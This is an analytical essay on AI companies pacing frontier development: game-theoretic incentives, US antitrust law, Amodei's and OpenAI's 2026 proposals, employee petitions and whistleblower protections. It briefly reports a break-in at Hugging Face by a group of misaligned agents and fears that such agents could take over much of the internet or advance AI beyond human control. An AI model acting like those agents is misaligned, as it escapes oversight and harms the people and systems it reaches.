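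A weak penalty doesn't change A's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. If the expected penalty, pF, is 0.5, racing still beats pacing by 0.5 whatever B does. In the assurance game, where A gets 4 if both pace and 3 if it races alone, the same penalty can change A's choice. Let q be the probability A assigns to B pacing. A paces when q is above one half without a penalty, and when q is above (1 − pF)/2 with one, so an expected penalty of 0.5 lowers the threshold to one quarter.

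Some proposals would let a government block a dangerous model instead of fining its maker. A block alone mostly removes the gain from racing. If a blocked A ends up no worse off than if it had paced, and the authorities catch only some violations, A still gains on average by racing. The block deters A only if A also loses something else, such as the money it spent on training.

The result changes if the law doesn't reach B, perhaps because B is foreign. In the table, A always has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and pF is above 1 for any company under the law.

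| Companies under the law | B's payoffs | Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | Prisoner's dilemma | Both pace | 3 | 3 |
| A only | Prisoner's dilemma | A paces, B races | 1 | 4 |
| A only | Assurance game | Both pace | 3 | 4 |

A law that restrains only A can leave it worse off than no law, while B gets the best outcome available. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, raised this case in August when he argued that a US agency for AI would handicap the country against China, which "will not adopt the same constraints", as Fortune (2026) reported.

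But Sacks's argument assumes that China would race whatever America did. If Chinese leaders would rather pace than race alone, a law that binds only American companies could be enough, because all they lack is confidence that the Americans will slow down, and the law would give them that. The payoffs also include only what matters to the companies. In Gan's model, one company that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely, so citizens could reasonably want a law that A would oppose.

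### What happened when chemical companies promised

The chemical industry offers some evidence on promises without penalties. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. In its first decade, the programme had no outside auditors and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

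Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic chemicals that plants report releasing. They calculated whether each plant released more or less than plants of similar size in the same line of business, weighting substances by toxicity. This let them compare members with non-members before and after the programme began.

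Companies that polluted more for their size and companies with well-known names were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that some companies, facing no penalties, had joined for the reputation and left the work to others.

The result has limits because plants report their own releases, and the programme also covered things the register doesn't measure. Companies also chose whether to join, so members' releases may have followed a different trend even without the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of the years 1988 to 2001. They found that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

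A few famous AI companies are easier to watch than hundreds of chemical firms, and researchers who disapprove can leave for a rival. But AI companies are probably more tempted to join an agreement and then do little, because a company that kept a promise to slow down could lose its place in the market, whereas a chemical company that kept its promise had to pay for cleaner equipment. The voluntary accord that the AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has the same weakness as the early Responsible Care program, because it relies on the companies to police themselves.

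### Why the companies can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to limit output as one of the plainest violations. A company risks a criminal fine of up to $100 million, an executive risks up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to, they would, on the face of it, be agreeing to limit output.

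A concern for safety is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous structures. The Court said that a defendant may not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that an industry with such an argument should take it to Congress.

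Businesses ordinarily use contracts to hold each other to their commitments. A contract to slow down would let each company sue any other that broke it, but the contract would violate antitrust law, so a court would not enforce it.

Antitrust law treats asking the government for a rule differently. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued a group of railroads for campaigning together for laws that would hurt trucking. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to persuade a government, even when competitors want the law for selfish reasons. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court confirmed that this includes appeals to executive officials. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

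The protection doesn't cover a sham petition, whose real purpose is to harm a competitor through the government process itself, or a boycott meant to put pressure on the government. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. By the same reasoning, AI companies may jointly ask Congress for a slowdown, but they would run a serious legal risk if they jointly stopped training until Congress acted. If Congress passed a law requiring a slowdown, each company would have to comply, so the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

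The distinction between a law and an agreement reached a court in September 2026, when four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging antitrust violations. On 12 September Amodei had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the companies to slow down together, and for the US government to mediate their talks or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman then said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. A day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

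Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies on 18 September on behalf of all other paying users. They allege that an illegal slowdown agreement lowers the value of what they pay for, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that cites no leaked documents and relies on press reports and the executives' own statements. The complaint calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption, which the Noerr-Pennington doctrine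 protects from antitrust liability.

The plaintiffs have a difficult case. Executives who praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to plead facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. They also have to show that the companies' products became worse or more expensive as a result. Still, the suit came six days after Amodei's essay, and a company lawyer who had warned against joint talks would feel vindicated.

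### Would a waiver be enough?

Companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Before then, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The Law360 title suggests that the administration was hostile by October. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had already questioned the companies' sincerity because they wanted more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the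 request for an exemption a ruse.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption and published their answers anonymously. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors. Another opposed any reading of the law that let agencies weigh safety against lost competition, expecting that they would soon weigh other social goals too. One argued that the developers had already shown they lack the right incentives, so the best policy was regulation in advance.

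People have good reason to fear that companies will use safety standards against competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. In 1988 the Supreme Court denied the steel conduit makers Noerr-Pennington protection, which shields efforts to influence government from antitrust liability, because the association was a private body, even though many governments routinely adopted its code as law.

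Antitrust law limits what AI companies can agree to, but they can still do a good deal together. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. Sharing safety test results or agreeing on how to report incidents is much easier to defend than agreeing not to train models above a certain size. Unfortunately, the limit on model size is the agreement that would slow frontier development. A business review letter would also give companies limited reassurance about such a limit, since it states only what the Justice Department intends and doesn't stop subscribers from suing.

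A waiver would make an agreement between the companies legal, but it would not add a penalty for breaking it, so F would stay at zero. That could be enough in an assurance game, where the companies mainly need to talk and to check on each other, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The companies might then write penalties into a contract, which the waiver would allow courts to enforce. But a contract binds only those who sign it. No employee of Musk's AI company was on the first-day list of signatories in July, and a start-up founded next year would not be bound by the contract. The strongest reason to ask for a law is that it also binds companies that would refuse to sign.

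### What the company leaders proposed

Amodei's requests became stricter during 2026. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had previously supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety tests, because the risks were still too vague to justify stricter rules. He now wanted outside experts to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but the proposal did not limit how fast a company could develop models.

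By September Amodei also wanted to limit how fast AI advanced, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a group of misaligned agents would attempt, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

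He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

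Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and without conditions. That step makes a company less secretive and causes it some embarrassment, but doesn't slow it down. The steps that would slow Anthropic down all depend on other people, which is what a company in either of the two games would prefer.

In November Amodei moved from coordination to legislation because, as VandeHei and Allen quote him, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block training as well as release. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh relays Reuters' observation that Anthropic's own 14-day wait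 is far shorter, which is roughly what one would expect from a company that fears losing ground by acting alone. Much of the restraint Amodei proposes therefore depends on the law.

On the same day, 30 November, Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the memo *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits, which may change over time, on how far AI exceeds human intelligence. They also propose that a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it crosses the next threshold. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Unlike Amodei's speed limit, which restricts how quickly a company may advance, this proposal restricts how far it may go at each stage.

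The memo is closer to an agreement between companies than to a law. Its authors call their position "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Neither of the two principles specifies who sets the limits or what happens to a company that crosses one. OpenAI suggests tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But training after the first stage can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone would leave a large gap. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the memo, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a threshold that a company must justify crossing is a limit of some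 kind. Yet OpenAI expects the limits to loosen as confidence in safety grows, so somebody has to judge when that confidence is justified. Under a voluntary scheme, that could be the company that wants to proceed.

Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements in September, so OpenAI isn't opposed to a law. But of the two November proposals, only Amodei's clearly includes both an inspector and a penalty.

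### Can a government hold the commitment?

Whether AI companies could rely on a government to enforce a law depends partly on p, the chance that it would notice a violation. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are hard to hide. A waiting period is much harder to check, because it forbids a way of using a model inside the company, and outsiders would see no change if researchers ignored it. An inspector would need internal records and people willing to explain them. Even the company may not know what is going on, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

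Embedded evaluators would help with this. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because governments back them with serious penalties. In the calculation above, evaluators raise p, but pF stays at zero until a law supplies F. His objection is right about Anthropic's voluntary arrangement but weaker against the November proposal, where the evaluators would work under a law.

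American law reaches other countries only partly. The United States can penalise a foreign company that sells there and restrict exports of the chips it needs. Chip controls reduce what a foreign rival can gain by racing, but they don't require it to limit its pace. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking agreement with China on safety, and he welcomes a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't bind either country, but it suggests that both governments see some danger in AI accidents.

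A government can also reverse its own rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. An act of Congress is harder to undo than an order, but it is also harder to pass, because passage and repeal both normally need the two houses and the president. The government is also tempted to loosen limits on AI, because it wants the economic growth and military power that AI promises, and the temptation will be strongest when a foreign rival seems close. This makes a permanent commitment unlikely. But Amodei's case for pacing needs only a year or two, which a law could provide even if a later Congress repealed it.

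The most serious worry about a law is what else a government might do with the power. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, or to declare it a risk to the military supply chain. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, a measure meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

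Workers at rival companies supported Anthropic in the "We Will Not Be Divided" letter and in court, where more than thirty employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, backed it in a brief. Their employers could have gained from Anthropic's exclusion, and OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

Five months later, many AI workers asked the same administration to help build the means to slow AI down. Nearly half of the first-day signatories worked for Anthropic, which the administration had tried to punish for saying no. They had more reason than most to fear giving the government more power over AI companies. They probably feared an uncontrolled race more, or saw no other body that could bind every American company. The statement also asks for an international effort and gives no official the power to stop anything,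 which may have made signing easier.

Some signatories had written about concentrated power before. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine of Thinking Machines, both on the first-day list for *Pacing the Frontier*, argued in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could end governments' and companies' dependence on ordinary people's work, and so remove much of their reason to look after those people. They opposed responses to AI risk that would centralize control of the technology. Amodei, another signatory, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could become "the ultimate tool of autocracy". His example is an army of drones that would follow unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse.

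He answers by defining the government's power narrowly. The government could block a model only over the four dangers he lists, after an assessment by outside experts, and with safeguards against political favouritism. These limits would not stop an official who was ready to ignore them, and a dispute over an alleged danger could keep a product off the market for months before a court ruled. But the government has already intervened without such a law. In 2026 it punished Anthropic with procurement powers designed for other purposes, and over the summer it restricted frontier models under few published rules. If a statute set out when officials may block a model, a company could cite it in court when they went further.

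## Why do employees ask, and not only executives?

When Amodei proposes a law, newspapers report it the same day, so it isn't obvious what an engineer at his company adds by signing a petition. The signatories partly answer this in their own words. Seventy of the 1,134 people on the first-day list for *Pacing the Frontier* left a public comment, and most explained why they had signed.

### What the signatories wrote

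The reasons fall into five groups. They overlap, because many people gave more than one reason, and the larger counts are approximate.

| Reason for signing | Comments | Example | Commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition stops anyone from slowing down | About 20 | "We can't do this unless everyone does." | Saul Reynolds-Haertle, Anthropic |
| Safety work or society needs more time | About 20 | "Let's take some time to check and act on the risks." | Riccardo Casero, Google |
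| The means to slow down should exist before a crisis | About 15 | "Capabilities cannot be reliably built during a crisis." | Dawn Song, Meta |
| Companies should not decide alone | Fewer than 10 | AI must not be "shaped solely by the demands of capital markets" | Toby Scales, Google |
| Rivalry or cooperation with China | 3 | "a geopolitical arms race with China" | Alex Zhao, OpenAI |

Some employees who blame competition include their own employer in that criticism. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Jon Wolverton, also of Google, thinks competition makes every lab do as little as it can about catastrophic risks.

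People who want more time want it for different reasons. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, describes safety teams sprinting every few months to prevent new risks. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google points out that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, worries that society isn't ready. A slowdown would help with Perez's and Dotiwalla's concerns only if safety research continued at full speed, and with Zhao's only if legislatures, courts and schools used the time to prepare.

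Employees who don't want companies to decide alone disagree about who should. Praneet Rathi of Anthropic favors the elected US government. Prakash Murugesan of Meta prefers a group of scientists, engineers and officials who answer to the public, and an anonymous OpenAI employee wants an effort that no single country owns. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start by making companies disclose more about how they train AI and use it internally, because voters can't decide about things they don't know about.

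Only three commenters named China, although Bessent and Sacks had treated it as the decisive objection to slowing down. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, answers that objection at more length in a blog post (O'Callahan, 2026, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). He generally despises the Chinese Communist Party, but argues that keeping control of AI is as much in its interest as in America's. Leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and Americans would notice if they stopped, so he thinks Americans can trust China more easily than China can trust them. His argument about trust is only partly right, because a company can publish one model and keep a stronger one to itself.

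Several people signed with reservations. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his comment "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture, where regulation serves the companies it should restrain. Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but prefers a planned attempt to a panicked one. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing means. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean moving effort into safety research without slowing research at all, which is hard to reconcile with the statement. By contrast, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, and David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon.

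The comments are a poor guide to what AI workers in general think. Only signatories could comment, and 94% of them didn't. Meta's staff made up 5% of the signatories but wrote a fifth of the comments, and at least five of the 14 Meta commenters work in safety, security or evaluation. Only five of the 70 commenters were anonymous, compared with nearly a quarter of signatories. In February 2026, Axios reported that most people at the leading companies were still confident they could steer the technology without great harm.

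### Leaving or speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice these workers face in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it could leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railway stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to protest had switched to trucks.

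He also noticed that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose work affects everyone. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools. Likewise, a researcher who quits an AI company because they fear a catastrophe is no safer from it afterwards.

The usual argument against quitting is that the company will hire someone else. Suppose a researcher speeds up a company's progress by 1%, and the replacement would speed it up by 0.9%. The resignation then slows the company by 0.1%, or about nine hours a year. Even if the company never filled the post, it would lose less than four days a year. The field as a whole may slow down even less, because people who leave one AI company often join another. Jan Leike, for example, criticised OpenAI's approach to safety when he left in May 2024, and in July 2026 he signed the statement as an employee of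 Anthropic.

Employees can also voice concerns by resigning. After Leike and others left OpenAI, Altman and Brockman publicly reaffirmed the company's commitment to safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). But giving a reassurance requires very little of a company.

The resignations of February 2026 achieved even less. Axios reported that in a single week, an Anthropic researcher announced his departure, partly to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns. Neither company visibly changed course. News also emerged that week that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had set up to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. That month, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Joshua Achiam, who had led the OpenAI team, stayed at the company and signed the July statement, though he hoped that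 the resulting powers would not be "expansive or excessive".

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, six weeks after signing the July statement. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote in posts that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw the posts.

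Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company, as Stanciuc describes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but Axios quotes him as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic could find someone else to do Coxon's work, but it could hardly dismiss his warning after Hubinger had endorsed it.

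Four days after Coxon left, Amodei called for the companies to slow down together. He gave other reasons in his essay, and there is no public evidence that the resignation prompted his call. Coxon's exit probably did more to inform the public than to slow Anthropic down. He could resign only once, and a tenth such resignation would attract less attention than the first.

### Inside knowledge and scarce skills

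Outside critics had made similar arguments about AI for years, but employees can add what they see at work, often months before the public does. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in his comment that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, "used to wish it was easier to find big training wins" and now half wishes it were harder. An anonymous Anthropic employee described a debate inside the companies over whether AI would advance itself beyond their control "in two years or four", and was alarmed that many outsiders still suspected such talk was marketing.

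Executives know these things too, but they also have a company to promote. If people in different jobs at rival companies describe the same change, an outsider has better reason to believe it. Some of the most useful testimony comes from people who rank between chief executives and junior staff. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported.

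The best researchers are also hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Curi concludes that any deal the companies strike with the government or with each other will also have to satisfy their top scientists.

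This is compatible with the argument that a company can replace anyone who quits, because a company may manage without one researcher but not without several hundred who leave together. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and most employees threatened to follow him. Fortune (2023) judged that the threat of losing so many staff ended the attempt to remove him, after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Researchers who threatened to quit unless their company slowed down would be in a weaker position, because their chief executive would probably oppose them and rivals would want to hire them to speed up their own work.

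### Brockman's second $25 million

The best-documented case of staff influence in 2026 concerns a political donation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and it backs candidates who favour AI. The group had announced that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first half, but the second, due in the first quarter of 2026, had not arrived by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

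Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity, but OpenAI employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post on the company's political position for staff. In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it.

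Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff in a message that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become for them, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, and it became known only when the *New York Times* reported it on 30 September. In July, OpenAI employees had said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The Alliance credited Brockman's reversal to pressure from inside and outside the company.

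Brockman's message is good evidence that staff pressure mattered, because he wrote it to the staff and cited the effect on them as a concern. Staff pressure probably wasn't the only cause. The payment was already late, and in May he had said he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending. His wording also leaves him free to give later. The employees' influence can't have come from their own donations, since $200,000 is less than 1% of the sum Brockman withheld. Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million by February, so it could manage without him.

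Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its technology. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives preferred to shape the rules because some regulation now seemed inevitable, and political backlash and safety incidents were adding to the pressure.

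All three explanations could be partly right. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, so at least one outsider also thought the researchers had real influence. But a White House official called the company an incredible partner. OpenAI also limits what it will tolerate from its staff. On 1 October it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

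A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's article argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, so a letter to the US government would not work. Researchers can indeed withhold their work from OpenAI but not from Congress. Their most promising way to get a law passed is probably to use that leverage to deter their employer from lobbying against it.

Employees at AI companies may not have leverage for long. Mowshowitz expects them to lose it over time, and if AI takes over more research each month, companies will need them less. The automated research that the signatories fear would therefore also weaken their influence over how companies use it.

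### Getting the first people to sign

Before employees can influence anyone, they have to solve a collective-action problem of their own, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off than if they had acted together. An employee who wants a petition to succeed will benefit if it does, whether or not they sign. One more signature adds little, but signing may annoy a manager or lose the employee a promotion. If everyone leaves it to the others, nobody signs. The risk to each person also falls as more people sign, because each signatory stands out less.

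In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten employees have these thresholds for signing a petition:

0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first employee signs without waiting for anyone, and the second follows. Everybody else wants to see at least three names, so the petition stops at two. Now suppose that one of the two people waiting for three names needs to see only two. That person signs third, which is enough for the other to sign fourth. The employee who was waiting for four names signs next, and so on until all ten have signed.

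The employees' opinions are almost the same in both cases, yet one petition gets two signatures and the other gets ten. A petition with few signatures is therefore weak evidence that staff don't care, and organisers can gain a great deal by making the first few signatures easier.

Organisers can let people sign anonymously, but an anonymous signature encourages others only if they believe a real colleague is behind it, so organisers also need proof of employment. The February letter to Google and OpenAI, "We Will Not Be Divided", had more than 450 signatures when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. All were from verified current employees, and about half were anonymous. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March. This growth is consistent with early signatures encouraging later ones, although news coverage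 would also have helped.

The July statement also allowed anonymous signatures, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the signatories as verified. But the anonymous share was about half that of the February letter. Signing openly was probably less risky in July because OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, whereas the February letter put pressure on the signatories' own managers.

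The organisers also seem to have collected most of the July signatures before publication, so nobody had to be the first to sign publicly. The site listed three chief scientists first, Schulman, Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, which must have reassured junior colleagues who were still deciding whether to sign.

Mild wording also lowers the threshold for signing. Sawyer and Deason might well have refused to sign a call for an immediate slowdown, and their signatures brought the total closer to the number more cautious colleagues were waiting for. But mild wording makes each signature less informative, because a signatory might still oppose any particular slowdown.

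### What a public list adds

John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, gave a similar reason, writing that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs see that all the others also want to slow down.

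Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose all the researchers at two rival companies want to slow down, but those at each company think the others want to race. In an assurance game, both companies will race, because each expects to be alone if it slows down. Secret polls would not help if each company saw only its own result. Even if each secretly obtained the other's poll, it would not know that the other had done the same. A public list of names avoids this problem because its readers know that the other side can read it too.

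The February letter relied on the same idea. In the passage Axios quotes, its signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Reece (2026) reprints another line, which gives the letter's purpose as creating "shared understanding and solidarity".

A list of employees is less useful for addressing the race between companies, because executives decide how fast each company moves. Common knowledge that everyone would like mutual restraint also changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. This list is also not enough for Klingner's hope for China, since nearly all the signatories worked for American companies.

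### Should they stop doing the work?

Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who works in operations at Anthropic, wrote in her comment that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". An obvious objection is that someone who believes this should stop helping a company do it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, can take a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, in a way that we are not for what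 others do if we refuse.

For AI workers, the effect of quitting depends partly on the job. Zachary Kenton leads a team at Google that works on overseeing advanced AI. If the team quit, there would be less safety research and the race would go on at much the same speed. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so he had less reason to think that staying made the world safer.

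According to Coxon, many people at OpenAI have not grasped how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe they must build advanced AI first because nobody else will act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble". Staff at every company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they create the race they cite as their reason for continuing.

Another reply is that people can want a rule for everyone and carry on as before until it exists, as the hockey players did with helmets. This is a weaker defence for AI researchers, who put other people at risk if they are right about the danger.

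The best reply is probably that if all the worried employees leave, less worried people will run the company. If everyone at Anthropic who signed in July had resigned, the company would have lost about a tenth of its staff, including many of the people most likely to object to its next decision. Hirschman described a similar problem at the Nigerian railway. But he also saw that members of an organisation doing public harm can become more and more convinced that they must stay to prevent something worse, so leaving gets harder as the harm grows.

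Employees could guard against this by deciding what would make them leave, before pay and habit make that harder to judge. None of the 70 commenters named such a condition. Coxon asked other researchers whether they would put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions, but he did not tell them to resign.

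## What protects an AI worker who goes to a government?

American employers can generally dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an AI worker who warns a government about their company needs a specific law to protect them. A 2024 dispute at OpenAI showed that a company could also pressure people who had already left.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. The next month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Company documents gave people 60 days to sign and let OpenAI exclude former employees from the occasional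 sales at which staff could turn equity into cash. OpenAI's shares didn't trade publicly, so there were few other ways to sell.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo would not sign, although he had nearly $2 million at stake. After Piper's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published documents containing such terms, some with Altman's signature. Within days, without an order from any court or regulator, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

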